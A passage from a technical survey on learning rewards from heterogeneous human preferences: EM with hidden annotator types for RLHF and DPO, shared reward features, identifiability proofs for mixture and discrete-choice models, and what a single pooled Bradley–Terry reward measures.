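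Some related methods attach the hidden type to something other than a person. *MiCRo* (2025) mixes $K$ Bradley–Terry models with weights that depend on the prompt, and draws the type separately for each comparison. *PrefMoE* (2026), a reward model for reinforcement learning, routes each trajectory to specialised parts of one network. These models can describe varied judgments, but they don't use the fact that the same person made several of them. The E-step above uses it through the product over $j$.

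### Whole people or fractions of people

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit an explicit reward model for each type and also call their procedure EM. Their E-step, however, places each person entirely in the type whose reward model gives the largest product of Bradley–Terry probabilities. The M-step then trains each reward model with the usual loss on the answers of the people placed in its group. The algorithm has no type shares. It maximises

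$$\sum_i\max_k\sum_j\log P_{ijk},$$

which is a different quantity from the likelihood of the mixture.

Suppose annotators of one type pick the more detailed of two responses with probability 0.7, and annotators of another type do so with probability 0.4. One annotator picks the detailed response twice and the brief one once. If the types are equally common, she belongs to the first with probability 0.60, and EM-DPO would weight her answers 0.60 toward the first type and 0.40 toward the second. If only a fifth of annotators belong to the first type, the weights would be 0.28 and 0.72. Chakraborty and colleagues' rule assigns her wholly to the first type in both cases.

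The difference shrinks as annotators answer more comparisons. If the types are equally common and everyone answers three such comparisons, the all-or-nothing rule puts 28% of annotators in the wrong group even when both rates are known exactly. With thirty comparisons each, it misplaces about 4%. The rule also takes less compute, because each answer trains one model instead of $K$. It is therefore a reasonable approximation only when annotators answer many informative questions, because with few answers it exaggerates the differences between types.

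Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use the same objective but share part of the reward model. They first learn a set of features from everyone's answers, then hold the features fixed and search for $K$ sets of weights and the best assignment of people to them. They also give a version based on DPO, with a separate language model per cluster. This version starts each model on the answers of one randomly chosen person. In every round, it draws $K$ people at random, assigns each of them to the model that best explains their answers, and takes a few gradient steps on those answers. After the last round, it assigns everyone to a model.

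### What the types can share

If each type has its own reward model, the M-step splits into $K$ independent training runs. What one type's annotators reveal about good writing then doesn't help train another type's model, even if both types value good writing equally.

An alternative is to give all types the same features and let each type weigh them differently:

$$r_k(x,y)=\theta_k\cdot\phi_\omega(x,y).$$

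Here $\phi_\omega$ is a list of features, such as the activations in the last layer of a neural network with parameters $\omega$, and $\theta_k$ holds type $k$'s weights. If the features are fixed in advance, as Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, assume, the M-step still splits, because each type then needs only a weighted logistic regression on known inputs. Training the features changes this. Write $\Delta\phi_{ij}$ for the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The gradients of the weighted objective are

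$$\begin{aligned}
\text{for }\theta_k:&\quad\sum_i\rho_{ik}\sum_j(1-P_{ijk})\,\Delta\phi_{ij},\\
\text{for }\omega:&\quad\sum_k\sum_i\rho_{ik}\sum_j(1-P_{ijk})\;\theta_k\cdot\frac{\partial\Delta\phi_{ij}}{\partial\omega}.
\end{aligned}$$

The gradient for $\omega$ sums over all types. A change to the features that improves the fit for one type alters the reward of every other type, so the M-step has to train all types together. Chidambaram and colleagues make the same point about language models that share parameters, and propose taking gradient steps on all the parameters jointly. One can also alternate, updating the weights with the features fixed and then the features with the weights fixed. If each of these updates is solved exactly, it cannot lower the objective, so EM's guarantee still holds.

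Annotators with opposite tastes can help train the same feature. Suppose a feature measures detail and has weight $+1$ for one type and $-1$ for the other. The gradient raises the feature for a detailed response when an annotator of the first type picks it, and also when an annotator of the second type rejects it, because the negative weight reverses the sign. In a pooled model, the gradients from these two answers would cancel.

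The features are not unique. Doubling a feature and halving everyone's weight on it changes no reward, and neither does rotating the features and weights together. The weights from two separate fits therefore aren't comparable. Park and colleagues assume that if people's weights point about evenly in all feature directions, the features are unique up to rotation and reflection. This condition can hold only if there are no more features than types, because the weights of $K$ types point in at most $K$ independent directions. That is a severe restriction for two or three types.

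A flexible network with at least as many features as types can represent any set of type rewards by making each reward one of the features. Sharing features across types therefore does not restrict which rewards the network can represent, and it helps because the layers that compute the features are trained on everyone's data.

### A common reward plus a type-specific term

It may seem more natural to separate what everyone values from what divides them:

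$$r_k(x,y)=r_0(x,y)+g_k(x,y).$$

The M-step again has to train all types together, since $r_0$ appears in every reward. This design also has a common part $r_0$ that cannot be determined from any amount of data, because adding any function $h$ to $r_0$ and subtracting it from every $g_k$ leaves all the rewards unchanged.

For example, suppose there are two equally frequent types, and the reward of a detailed response minus that of a brief one is $1.0$ for the first type and $-0.5$ for the second. A common reward of $0.25$ with type terms of $0.75$ and $-0.75$ produces these values, and so does a common reward of $1.0$ with type terms of $0$ and $-1.5$. Both decompositions predict that the first type chooses the detailed response 73% of the time and the second type 38%. A reader who took the common reward for a shared human value would conclude from the first decomposition that people slightly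 like detail, and from the second that they strongly like it.

One suitable restriction is that the type terms average to zero for every prompt and response,

$$\sum_k w_k\,g_k(x,y)=0,$$

which makes $r_0$ the average reward of the population. In a neural network, the analyst can impose it by subtracting the weighted average of the type outputs from each of them. Penalising large type terms has the same effect. For given rewards, the penalty $\sum_k w_k g_k^2$ is smallest when the common reward absorbs the average and the type terms average to zero.

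The restriction alone doesn't reduce the amount of data needed. It removes one redundant function, which still leaves as many free functions as there are types. To gain from sharing, the analyst has to make the type terms simpler than the common reward, for instance by using a whole language model for $r_0$ and a few weights for each $g_k$. A penalty also helps, because it pulls the types' rewards towards each other unless the types' answers clearly differ.

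A more restrictive design lets people differ only in how consistently they choose. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) combines one linear reward with a scale that represents rationality, and estimates both by alternating gradient steps. If the scale is positive, people can differ in how reliably they pick the better response, but not in which response they consider better. If most annotators prefer detailed responses, the model would therefore treat someone who prefers brief ones as unreliable.

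### Shared constraints in a grid world

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, apply a shared component to sequences of actions. Several people walk through a grid towards the same goal. They have different tastes in terrain, but some cells are forbidden to all of them. From unlabelled walks, the method infers both the forbidden cells, which make up the shared component, and each type's weights on the terrain. A walk $\tau$ that avoids the forbidden set $C$ has probability

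$$P_k(\tau\mid C)=\frac{\exp R_k(\tau)}{Z_k(C)},$$

where $R_k(\tau)$ is the walk's total reward for type $k$ and $Z_k(C)$ adds up $\exp R_k$ over all allowed walks. Any walk through $C$ has probability zero.

The E-step computes type probabilities for each walk. The M-step updates the shares and then each type's weights, using gradient steps like those in multi-intention inverse reinforcement learning. It then considers every cell that no one visited, forbids the one that most increases the likelihood of all the walks together, and repeats this until the gain falls below a threshold. Forbidding an unvisited cell removes walks from $Z_k(C)$ that nobody took, which makes the observed walks more probable for every type. Only the threshold therefore keeps the method from forbidding every cell that people happened to miss.

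In the main test, Shah and colleagues mixed ten walks by an expert who preferred grass with ten by one who preferred rocks, with water forbidden to both. The method recovered a positive weight on each type's preferred terrain. It correctly marked the water cells as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary cells that neither expert had visited. These errors come from a version of the ambiguity between common and type-specific terms. People may all avoid a cell because it is forbidden or because they all prefer to go elsewhere.

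On a five-by-five grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods built for a single type of expert. Little of this improvement comes from modelling hidden types. When Shah and colleagues ran their method on 50 random data sets that contained both experts, the error was 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Adding the second type made the average walk only about 3% more probable. The experiment shows that EM can estimate a shared component alongside the types, but a model with a single type would have found the forbidden cells almost as well. Both experts avoid water whatever their tastes, so pooling their walks does little harm to the estimated constraints.

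### How much to share

Estimating rewards separately for each type avoids the bias from sharing too much, but the estimates are noisier because each uses less data. Suppose we have 400 answers about one pair of responses, divided equally among four known types with fairly weak preferences. The estimated reward difference has a standard error of about 0.1 using all 400 answers and about 0.2 using one type's 100 answers. The pooled estimate therefore has a smaller mean squared error for a type unless that type's true value differs from the pooled value by more than about 0.17. Near indifference, a difference of that size changes the probability of choosing a response from 50% to 54%. In practice the types are unknown, which adds further error to the separate estimates.

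Park and colleagues prove a bound on this trade-off for their clustering method. They let every person have their own weights, so a cluster's reward is an approximation even for its own members. With $N$ people, $n$ answers from each, $d$ shared features and $K$ clusters, the average loss in expected reward is at most of the order

$$\Big(\frac{dK}{n}+\frac{d\,M}{Nn}+D_K^2\Big)^{1/4},$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and a smaller term. $M$ measures how flexible the class of reward models is, and $D_K$ measures how far people's answers differ from those of their cluster. More clusters raise the first term and lower $D_K$. The error from learning the shared features, in the middle, shrinks as more people contribute, even if each of them answers no more questions.

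The bound shows the direction of the trade-off better than its size. Its first term does not shrink as people are added, although a cluster with more members should yield a more precise reward. Park and colleagues attribute the slow rate mainly to their proof, which has to cover every possible assignment of people to clusters. An analyst therefore can't use the formula to find the best number of clusters. Chidambaram and colleagues instead choose $K$ by testing the fitted models on extensive answers from a small, diverse set of people.

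Sharing features saves the most parameters when there are many separate rewards to learn. Suppose a language model represents each response with 4,096 numbers, which are compressed linearly into ten shared features. For 1,000 people with individual rewards, the compression and the weights take about 51,000 parameters, compared with 4.1 million for separate rewards on the original numbers. For four types, sharing would take about 41,000 parameters and separate rewards only 16,384. With so few types, the saving has to come from sharing the deeper layers of the network. In their experiments, Park and colleagues froze the first 70% of a language model's layers, trained the rest as shared layers, and gave each person or cluster its own final layer.

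Sun and colleagues object that a fixed set of reward models fails for people unlike anyone in the training data. Shared features help here, because the analyst can keep the network unchanged and fit new weights to such a person's answers, as Park and colleagues propose. This works only if the features include what that person cares about. Sun and colleagues prefer a transformer that infers a person's reward from example answers without retraining. But they prove that a simplified one-layer version, which averages the answers and applies a fixed linear map, stays wrong for some people even with unlimited binary answers. Logistic regression on the same answers would recover the weights if the comparisons varied along every feature.

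### What comparisons lack

Preference comparisons have no state transitions, so we can't learn anything from them about how people trade off present and future rewards. But without transitions, a study that assigns prompts at random doesn't have to correct for the state in which each person's record begins.

Annotators often answer too few comparisons for us to infer their type. Three toll trips were enough to identify a driver like Ruth. But if two types of annotator choose the detailed response with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, it takes about 36 comparisons on average to raise the probability of an annotator's true type from 0.50 to around 0.95. On many prompts, the types' choice probabilities will differ even less, or not at all.

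The reward model is also far larger than the models in the economic applications. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that learning one person's linear reward from that person's answers alone takes at least as many varied comparisons as there are features, which is impractical for a large model. Grouping people into types reduces the number of comparisons needed from each person, but a large network can memorise the answers of whoever is first assigned to it. If one type's model gives probability 0.9 to each of five answers it has memorised and a rival model gives 0.5, the E-step returns a type probability of 0.95 even if the two types have identical tastes. The next M-step then gives those answers still more weight in training the model, which reinforces the accidental grouping. Computing type probabilities from answers held out of training would guard against this, but it requires several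 answers from each person.

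## Proofs about when hidden types can be recovered

The EM algorithm returns an estimate whatever data it receives. Given one answer per person, it still produces two rewards and two shares, even though very different ones might fit the answers equally well. More data of the same kind helps only if the rewards and shares are identified, meaning that unlimited data of that kind would determine them uniquely. Identification takes two steps here. The data must determine each type's share and choice probabilities, and those probabilities must then determine the type's reward. The two steps need different assumptions, and most of the theorems below concern only one of them.

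### One answer per person

Suppose rewards are linear in known features, $r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, and that half the annotators have weights $\theta$ and the other half have $-\theta$. For two responses whose features differ by $\Delta\phi$, write $z=\theta\cdot\Delta\phi$. The fraction of annotators who pick the first response is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(z)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-z)=\tfrac12,$$

because $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$. This holds for every comparison, and a population of indifferent annotators gives the same result. Chidambaram and colleagues use this example to prove that one binary answer per person cannot identify the distribution of weights, however many people answer.

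The split doesn't have to be even. If 60% of annotators have weights $\theta$ and 40% have $-\theta$, the first response wins with probability $0.4+0.2\,\sigma(z)$. It wins with the same probability if 20% have weights $\theta$ and 80% are indifferent, because two people with opposite rewards are indistinguishable from two indifferent people when answers are binary and anonymous.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider each question separately and assume nothing about how answers depend on rewards. An even split can then arise because everyone answers at random, because half the people firmly prefer each response, or because people see no difference and pick one only because the form requires it. They prove that anonymous forced choices determine only the overall balance of opinion. Unless everyone gives the same answer, many combinations of lasting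 disagreement and forced choice fit the same data.

### How many answers from each person

Two answers from each person are enough to distinguish a mix of opposed types from a population where everyone is indifferent. If half the drivers are like Ruth and half are like Daniel, a driver makes the same choice on two mornings 79% of the time, compared with 50% if all are indifferent.

Saravanan and colleagues prove a general version. If answers are coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the covariance between one person's two answers equals the variance, across people, of their average answers. The gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with herself is half this variance. In the example these rates are 50% and 21%, so the variance is 0.58. The result assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know her type. If an annotator remembered her first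 answer and repeated it, a random choice would look like a firm preference. Repeating a question also can't reveal forced choices, which show up only if people may abstain.

Two answers per person are enough to show that people differ, but not to identify the types. Suppose 40% of commuters take the toll road with probability 0.97 and 60% with probability 0.19, instead of half choosing like Ruth and half like Daniel. The toll road's share is still one half, and a driver's choices on two mornings still agree 79% of the time. We can distinguish the two populations with a third morning, because 34.3% of drivers take the toll road all three times in the original population and 36.5% do in the other.

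To recover $K$ types from a single yes/no question, we need each person to answer it at least $2K-1$ times. Let $p_k$ be the probability that type $k$ answers yes. From $T$ answers per person, we can learn only the population averages of $p, p^2,\dots,p^T$. The $K$ probabilities and $K-1$ free population shares make $2K-1$ unknowns, so fewer than $2K-1$ averages cannot determine them all.

These $2K-1$ averages are also enough to identify the population. Suppose two different populations of $K$ types had the same $2K-1$ averages. Together they would contain at most $2K$ distinct probabilities. Pick one of these, and take a polynomial of degree $2K-1$ that is zero at all the others. The polynomial has the same average in both populations, so both must have the same share of people at the probability we picked. This holds for every probability we could pick, so the populations are identical.

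*On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) proves the bound for observations of any kind. Any mixture of $K$ distributions can be recovered from groups of $2K-1$ observations, but for every $K$ there is a mixture that cannot be recovered from groups of $2K-2$. To guarantee recovery, each person must therefore give three answers if there are two types, and nineteen if there are ten.

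Fewer observations can be enough when questions have more possible answers. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, show that $(2K-1)/(n-1)$ observations are enough if every $n$ of the types' distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. With two possible answers, $n$ is at most 2, so the number stays at $2K-1$. With three possible answers, $n$ can be 3, and recovering four types then takes four answers from each person instead of seven. If all the types' distributions are linearly independent, three observations are enough for any number of types, according to *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020). The same paper gives a stricter condition under which two are enough. Softmax choices never meet it,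 because it requires each type to make some choice that the others never make, and under softmax every type makes every choice with some probability.

### Choices in changing states

Economists rarely see people answer the same question repeatedly. They see choices in different states, and this variation helps a great deal in recovering hidden types. In *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (2006), a working paper published in revised form in 2009, Kasahara and Shimotsu prove that three periods can be enough to recover many types. In their simplest model, past actions affect a choice only through the current state, any state can follow any other, and states change in the same way for all types.

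A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose two equally common types of driver take the toll road in heavy traffic with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3. The first recorded morning has light traffic and ends with a trip on the toll road with probability 0.4 for the first type and 0.1 for the second. After correcting for how often traffic is heavy, the analyst can compute two tables from the records:

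$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.55\\0.55&0.365\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.175\\0.175&0.1325\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries 0.55 and 0.365 in $A$ are the probabilities of taking the toll road on one later morning with heavy traffic and on two such mornings. $B$ contains the same probabilities multiplied by the chance of that particular first morning. Let $L$ be the unknown matrix with rows $(1,\,0.8)$ and $(1,\,0.3)$, $W$ the diagonal matrix of type shares, and $D$ the diagonal matrix with entries 0.4 and 0.1. Then $A=L^{\top}WL$ and $B=L^{\top}WDL$, which gives

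$$A^{-1}B=L^{-1}DL=\begin{pmatrix}-0.08&-0.144\\0.6&0.58\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0.4 and 0.1, and its left eigenvectors are $(1,\,0.8)$ and $(1,\,0.3)$. The analyst recovers each type's behaviour from these without knowing who belongs to which type. The overall frequency of 0.55 then gives each type's share of the population.

With $K$ types, $L$ has a column of ones and $K-1$ columns of choice probabilities, one for each of $K-1$ states. The proof needs three things:

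- There must be at least three periods and at least $K-1$ observed states.
- The types must respond differently enough to the state for $L$ to have an inverse. This fails if a third type's choice probabilities lie exactly halfway between those of the other two in every state.
- The types must differ in how often their records begin with some particular state and action. Otherwise two eigenvalues coincide, and the proof needs a fourth period.

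Three periods and three states are enough to recover up to four types. With five periods, the limit rises to ten, because combinations of choices across several periods add columns.

If the way states change depends on the type, the move from today's state to tomorrow's also carries information about the type, and choices in different periods can no longer be treated as separate observations. Kasahara and Shimotsu therefore look only at histories that pass through one fixed state and action in periods 1, 3 and 5. Periods 2, 4 and 6 then serve as three separate observations, so the proof needs at least six periods. Six periods are also enough if yesterday's choice directly affects today's.

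The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. The engine problem violates the assumption that any state can follow any other, since mileage never falls unless the manager replaces the engine. It is hard to tell in advance whether $L$ is invertible, because $L$ contains the unknown choice probabilities. Kasahara and Shimotsu give a version of this condition that the analyst can check on $A$ and $B$ for an assumed number of types. Bunting (2023) argues in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* that such conditions are still difficult to verify, and instead derives one from assumptions about the reward.

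The result applies to preference comparisons if we treat the pair of responses as the state. A study that assigns pairs at random satisfies the simplest model's assumptions, as long as one answer doesn't influence the next. Recovering ten types would then take three linked answers from each annotator instead of nineteen, provided the study uses at least nine pairs to which the types respond in linearly independent ways. However, many annotators would have to judge the same pairs, and large preference data sets often contain only one answer per pair.

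### What a formula for the reward adds

The results so far allow any choice probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model connects the answers to different questions, which can make even single anonymous answers informative. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that with five or more items, anonymous pairwise comparisons determine the rewards and shares of two Bradley–Terry types, except in a set of cases with measure zero. Five items give ten pairs for nine unknowns (four reward differences for each type and one share), while four items give six pairs for seven unknowns.

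Zhang and colleagues write the problem as polynomial equations. Since having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution, they use computer algebra to show that, at one numerical example, the only solutions are the true types and the same types with their labels swapped. They then use a theorem from algebraic geometry to extend this count to almost all other parameter values. The proof covers only the case of two types.

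The opposed types from the start of this section are among the exceptions. Types that aren't exactly opposed can still be hard to detect, because pooled frequencies are usually close to those of a single type with a weak preference. For example, if one type prefers the first response by 1 unit of reward, the pooled frequency is 54.6%, and the best single-type explanation predicts 55.0%, it would take about 75,000 answers to tell the two percentages apart on one comparison.

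A third option removes the exception. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, study people who each choose once from a menu and whose weights $\theta$ follow an unknown distribution. Chidambaram and colleagues apply their theorem to annotators who pick the best of three or more responses. It rests on four assumptions:

- Each person chooses among at least three options.
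- The features vary continuously in a region around the point where all the options have the same features. The region can be small.
- A person's weights are independent of the options she sees.
- The moments of the weights (their averages, average squares and so on) don't grow too fast. This technical requirement, called Carleman's condition, ensures that the moments determine the distribution. Normal distributions satisfy it, and so does any finite number of types.

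Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), in a working paper with the same title, give a proof that also explains why two options are not enough. With a single feature $x$, the probability of choosing an option is $P(x)=\mathbb{E}[g(\theta x)]$, where $g$ is the choice formula and the average runs over people. Differentiating $l$ times at $x=0$ gives

$$P^{(l)}(0)=g^{(l)}(0)\;\mathbb{E}[\theta^{\,l}].$$

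The left side comes from the data and $g$ is known, so each derivative yields one moment of the weights unless $g^{(l)}(0)$ is zero. With two options, $g$ is the logistic function, whose second, fourth and other even derivatives vanish at zero. Two-option data therefore determine only the odd moments, which are zero for an even split between $\theta$ and $-\theta$. With three options, varying one option's feature while keeping the others at zero gives $g(z)=e^z/(2+e^z)$, and none of its derivatives vanish at zero.

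Suppose $z=2$ for half the people and $z=-2$ for the other half. Those who like the feature choose the option that has it 79% of the time, and those who dislike it choose that option 6% of the time. The pooled frequency is 42.5%, whereas indifferent people would choose the option 33.3% of the time. The two types no longer cancel because those who dislike the option divide their choices between the other two.

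Bajari and colleagues propose keeping two options and assuming that people's weights on different features are statistically independent. The average of $\theta_2^2$, for instance, is then the average of $\theta_1\theta_2^2$ divided by the average of $\theta_1$. This doesn't work for the opposed types, because their average weight is zero and the formula would divide by it.

### Shared components and linked answers

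Binary answers reveal much more about hidden types if all types share part of the reward. Suppose everyone values accuracy equally, and the first response is more accurate by 1 unit of reward. Half the annotators like its style by 2 units and the other half dislike it by 2. The first response wins with probability $\tfrac12\sigma(3)+\tfrac12\sigma(-1)=0.61$. If nobody cared about style, it would win with probability $\sigma(1)=0.73$. The shared component keeps the opposed types from cancelling, so single anonymous answers can reveal them. The analyst has to know that the weight on accuracy is the same for everyone, or at least has the same sign. According to Bajari and colleagues, Ichimura and Thompson proved in 1997 that a common sign on one weight is enough for binary choice if the features vary over an unlimited range.

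When types are fitted together with a partly shared reward model, a common reward with the same non-zero effect on all types helps to identify them. Shared features with free weights for each type don't help, because $\theta$ and $-\theta$ remain possible. The shared network of the previous section can therefore reduce the noise in the estimates without making the types identifiable.

Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that binary comparisons are insufficient for learning diverse preferences, however large the data set. Their proof supports this only when each person gives one answer, as in their experiment on two versus three options. They also show that many binary answers from one person determine her weights $\theta$. The log-odds of each answer equal $\theta\cdot\Delta\phi$, so comparisons that vary along every feature give enough equations to solve for $\theta$. As the previous section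 noted, this is impractical for a large model.

But an analyst who wants the distribution of weights doesn't have to learn each person's weights separately. The derivative argument also works for two linked binary answers. Let one person answer two comparisons with features $x_1$ and $x_2$. The probability that she picks the first response both times is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\theta x_1)\sigma(\theta x_2)]$. Differentiating once in $x_1$ and $l-1$ times in $x_2$, at zero, gives

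$$\sigma'(0)\;\sigma^{(l-1)}(0)\;\mathbb{E}[\theta^{\,l}].$$

For even $l$, both derivatives have odd order and neither is zero. The even moments that single answers leave out can therefore be recovered from pairs of answers, under the theorem's other assumptions. A study does not need a third option if it records which answers came from the same annotator. If it collects only one choice from each annotator, it needs either a third option or a component that all types share.

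These results need fewer answers than the $2K-1$ bound because they assume the logistic formula. If the formula is wrong, the recovered types may be wrong too. The results also assume an unlimited number of people. In a finite sample, high-order derivatives of a choice frequency are extremely hard to estimate, and the theorems do not guarantee that a few thousand annotators would be enough.

### From choice probabilities to rewards

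Suppose now that we know each type's choice probabilities exactly. In a dynamic model they still don't determine the type's reward. Take any function $\Phi_k(s)$ of the state and define

$$\tilde r_k(s,a)=r_k(s,a)+\Phi_k(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi_k(s').$$

Researchers call this change potential shaping. The sum $Q_k(s,a) + \Phi_k(s)$ solves the soft Bellman equation for the new reward. Since the added term is the same for every action in a state, the softmax choice probabilities do not change.

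For example, let $\beta=0.9$ and let $\Phi$ be 10 when a driver owns a toll pass and 0 when she doesn't. Under the shaped reward, buying a pass lowers today's reward by 9 and raises the value of tomorrow's state by 10, which is worth 9 today. The two changes cancel, so she buys passes exactly as often as before. We can't tell from her choices whether she dislikes buying passes and enjoys owning them, or has no feelings about either.

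Kang presents the full theorem, which goes back to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. If the discount factor and the probabilities of state changes are known, two rewards give the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ by potential shaping. This leaves one number per state undetermined for each type. With three types and 1,000 states, that is 3,000 numbers, even if the types are known perfectly. In preference comparisons, where $\beta=0$, the shaping term is $\Phi_k(x)$. It changes the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which response is better.

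An anchor action removes this freedom. Suppose the reward of one action $a_0$ is zero in every state. The inversion formula from the section on EM, applied to that action, becomes

$$V_k(s)=-\log\pi_k(a_0\mid s)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a_0)\,V_k(s').$$

This is a set of linear equations with one solution, and it contains no unknown rewards. After solving for $V_k$, the analyst uses the choice probabilities to compute $Q_k(s,a)=V_k(s)+\log\pi_k(a\mid s)$, then subtracts the discounted future value to get the reward. For Ruth, with a single state, $\beta=0.9$ and the free road as anchor, $V=2.13/0.1=21.3$. The value of the toll road is then 21.1, and subtracting the discounted future value of 19.1 gives a reward of 2.

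Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. The anchor can still affect counterfactuals, as Bunting notes, citing work by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang. Suppose the ticket office starts making mistakes, and half of all purchases fail to produce a pass. If the driver's true reward is the shaped one, buying still lowers her reward by the extra 9 units, but the benefit is now worth only 4.5 on average, so she will buy less often than the unshaped reward predicts. An analyst whose anchor led to the unshaped reward would therefore overestimate her purchases, even though that reward correctly predicted her behaviour before the mistakes began.

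Some work in inverse reinforcement learning avoids the anchor by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. Kang examines a well-known version, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to tell expert behaviour from a learned policy and is meant to split the classifier's score into a reward and a shaping term. Even the ideal classifier contains only the expert's choice probabilities, so the reward can't be separated from the shaping term without further conditions, including that actions have no random consequences.

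### Comparing rewards across types

Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards doesn't change its choices, but it can change which type counts as worst off. This matters if a designer wants to maximise the reward of the worst-off type. Giving the anchor action the same reward for every type fixes the constants, but it assumes that the action is equally good for everyone. Comparing only reward differences within each type avoids this assumption. Chidambaram and colleagues, for example, combine their language models by minimising the largest regret. A type's regret is the reward it loses compared with the model trained for that type, so the added constant cancels out.

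Choices reveal each type's rewards only relative to the size of its taste shocks, so averages across types depend on the assumption that everyone's shocks are equally large. In units of their own shocks, Ruth prefers the toll road by 2 and Daniel prefers the free road by 2, so the average preference is zero. If Daniel's shocks are twice as large as Ruth's, his preference is 4 in her units, and the average favours the free road by 1. We can't tell from any record of their choices which average is right. If the reward includes money, the analyst can express each type's rewards in dollars, and the size of the shocks drops out. But the average then assumes instead that a dollar is worth the same to Ruth and Daniel.

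Some reward models assign rationality scales to annotators, which raises the same difficulty. If all annotators have the same reward, their relative consistency can be estimated, since one person's log-odds are then a fixed multiple of another's. If rewards and rationality both vary freely, only their product can be recovered. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that one annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others, and leaves open the question of when such models can be identified from sparse and conflicting comparisons.

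### Types or a continuum

Chidambaram and colleagues concede that preferences probably lie on a continuous spectrum, but defend discrete types as a common approximation. Fox and colleagues prove that a whole distribution of weights can be recovered without assuming types, but their theorem covers only one-off choices.

Bunting proves a similar result for dynamic choice with a short panel. A person can have a different weight for each action, and these weights can follow any continuous or discrete distribution, subject to mild conditions. But the model is more restrictive in other ways. The shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, the discount factor is known, one action has a reward of zero, and states change smoothly and in the same way for everyone. Some state variables must also vary continuously and affect everyone's rewards in the same non-zero way. This last requirement serves the same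 purpose as the shared weight on accuracy above, and it lets the theorem cover choices between two actions.

Under Bunting's assumptions, the data determine the exact number of types if that number is finite, whereas without such assumptions they generally give only a lower bound. His estimator places many possible weights on a fixed grid and estimates the share of people at each point. It looks like an ordinary finite mixture, but the number of grid points controls the accuracy of an approximation and is not an estimate of the number of types.

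With few answers per person, an analyst often can't distinguish separate types from a continuum. Suppose drivers' probabilities of taking the toll road are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we see each driver on three mornings. Two equally common types with probabilities 0.21 and 0.79 would produce the same distribution of choices. The two populations differ only once we see a fourth morning, when 20.0% of drivers in the continuous population have taken the toll road every time, compared with 19.4% in the two-type population. The $2K-1$ bound still holds, since no other pair of types fits the three mornings, but we can identify the types from those mornings only if we already know that there are two.

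Flexible estimates also leave open whether the groups are real. Kitamura and Laage (2018), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Finite Mixtures*, note that when analysts maximise the likelihood and let the distribution of tastes take any form, the estimate is typically a few separate points. They take this as a sign that a finite mixture is flexible enough for practical work. It is weaker evidence that the groups are real, because a continuous population can produce the same pattern. Whether they are real matters little for predicting how often drivers as a whole will use the toll road under similar conditions. It matters more for training a separate language model for each type, since in the evenly spread population most drivers are poorly described by both 0.21 and 0.79.

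## Proofs about what a single pooled reward measures

Whether a pooled reward is misleading depends on what it is used for. It can perfectly predict how often people as a whole choose each option, yet fail to rank the options correctly by average reward, identify the best option for the worst-off type, or predict what people would do in a new environment.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

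Suppose that 60% of people prefer option A to option B by 2 units of reward, and the other 40% prefer B by 4. People then choose A with probability

$$0.6\,\sigma(2)+0.4\,\sigma(-4)=0.536 .$$

A pooled Bradley–Terry reward reproduces this frequency by placing A ahead by $\log(0.536/0.464)=0.14$. The average reward places A behind by 0.40, because $0.6\times2-0.4\times4=-0.40$.

| Purpose | Answer from the pooled reward | Answer from the two types |
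|---|---|---|
| Predict how often people choose A | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Rank by average reward | A ahead by 0.14 | B ahead by 0.40 |
| Keep the largest loss of any type small | A, which costs the minority 4 units | B, which costs the majority 2 units |
| Predict how often people choose A once it is worth 1 unit more to everyone | 75.8% | 59.1% |

The ranking reverses because the logistic curve flattens. People who dislike A by 4 units already choose B 98% of the time, so a stronger dislike barely changes their choices. If the minority disliked A by 40 units instead, A's average reward would fall by another 14.4 units, but people would choose A only 0.7 percentage points less often.

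Pooling also shrinks the estimates of rewards that everyone shares. In the previous section's example, where annotators agree about accuracy but split over style, the pooled estimate of the reward for accuracy would be 0.45 units instead of 1.

In both examples, the pooled fit averages people's choices and not their rewards. For rewards that are linear in features, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) expresses this as an identity. In the notation used here, the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

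$$\mathbb E\big[\sigma(\hat\theta\cdot\Delta\phi)\,\Delta\phi\big]=\mathbb E\big[P(y_1\succ y_2)\,\Delta\phi\big],$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference in features between two responses and $P$ is the frequency of a choice in the whole population. The predicted choices have the same average as the real ones when we weight both by the feature differences.

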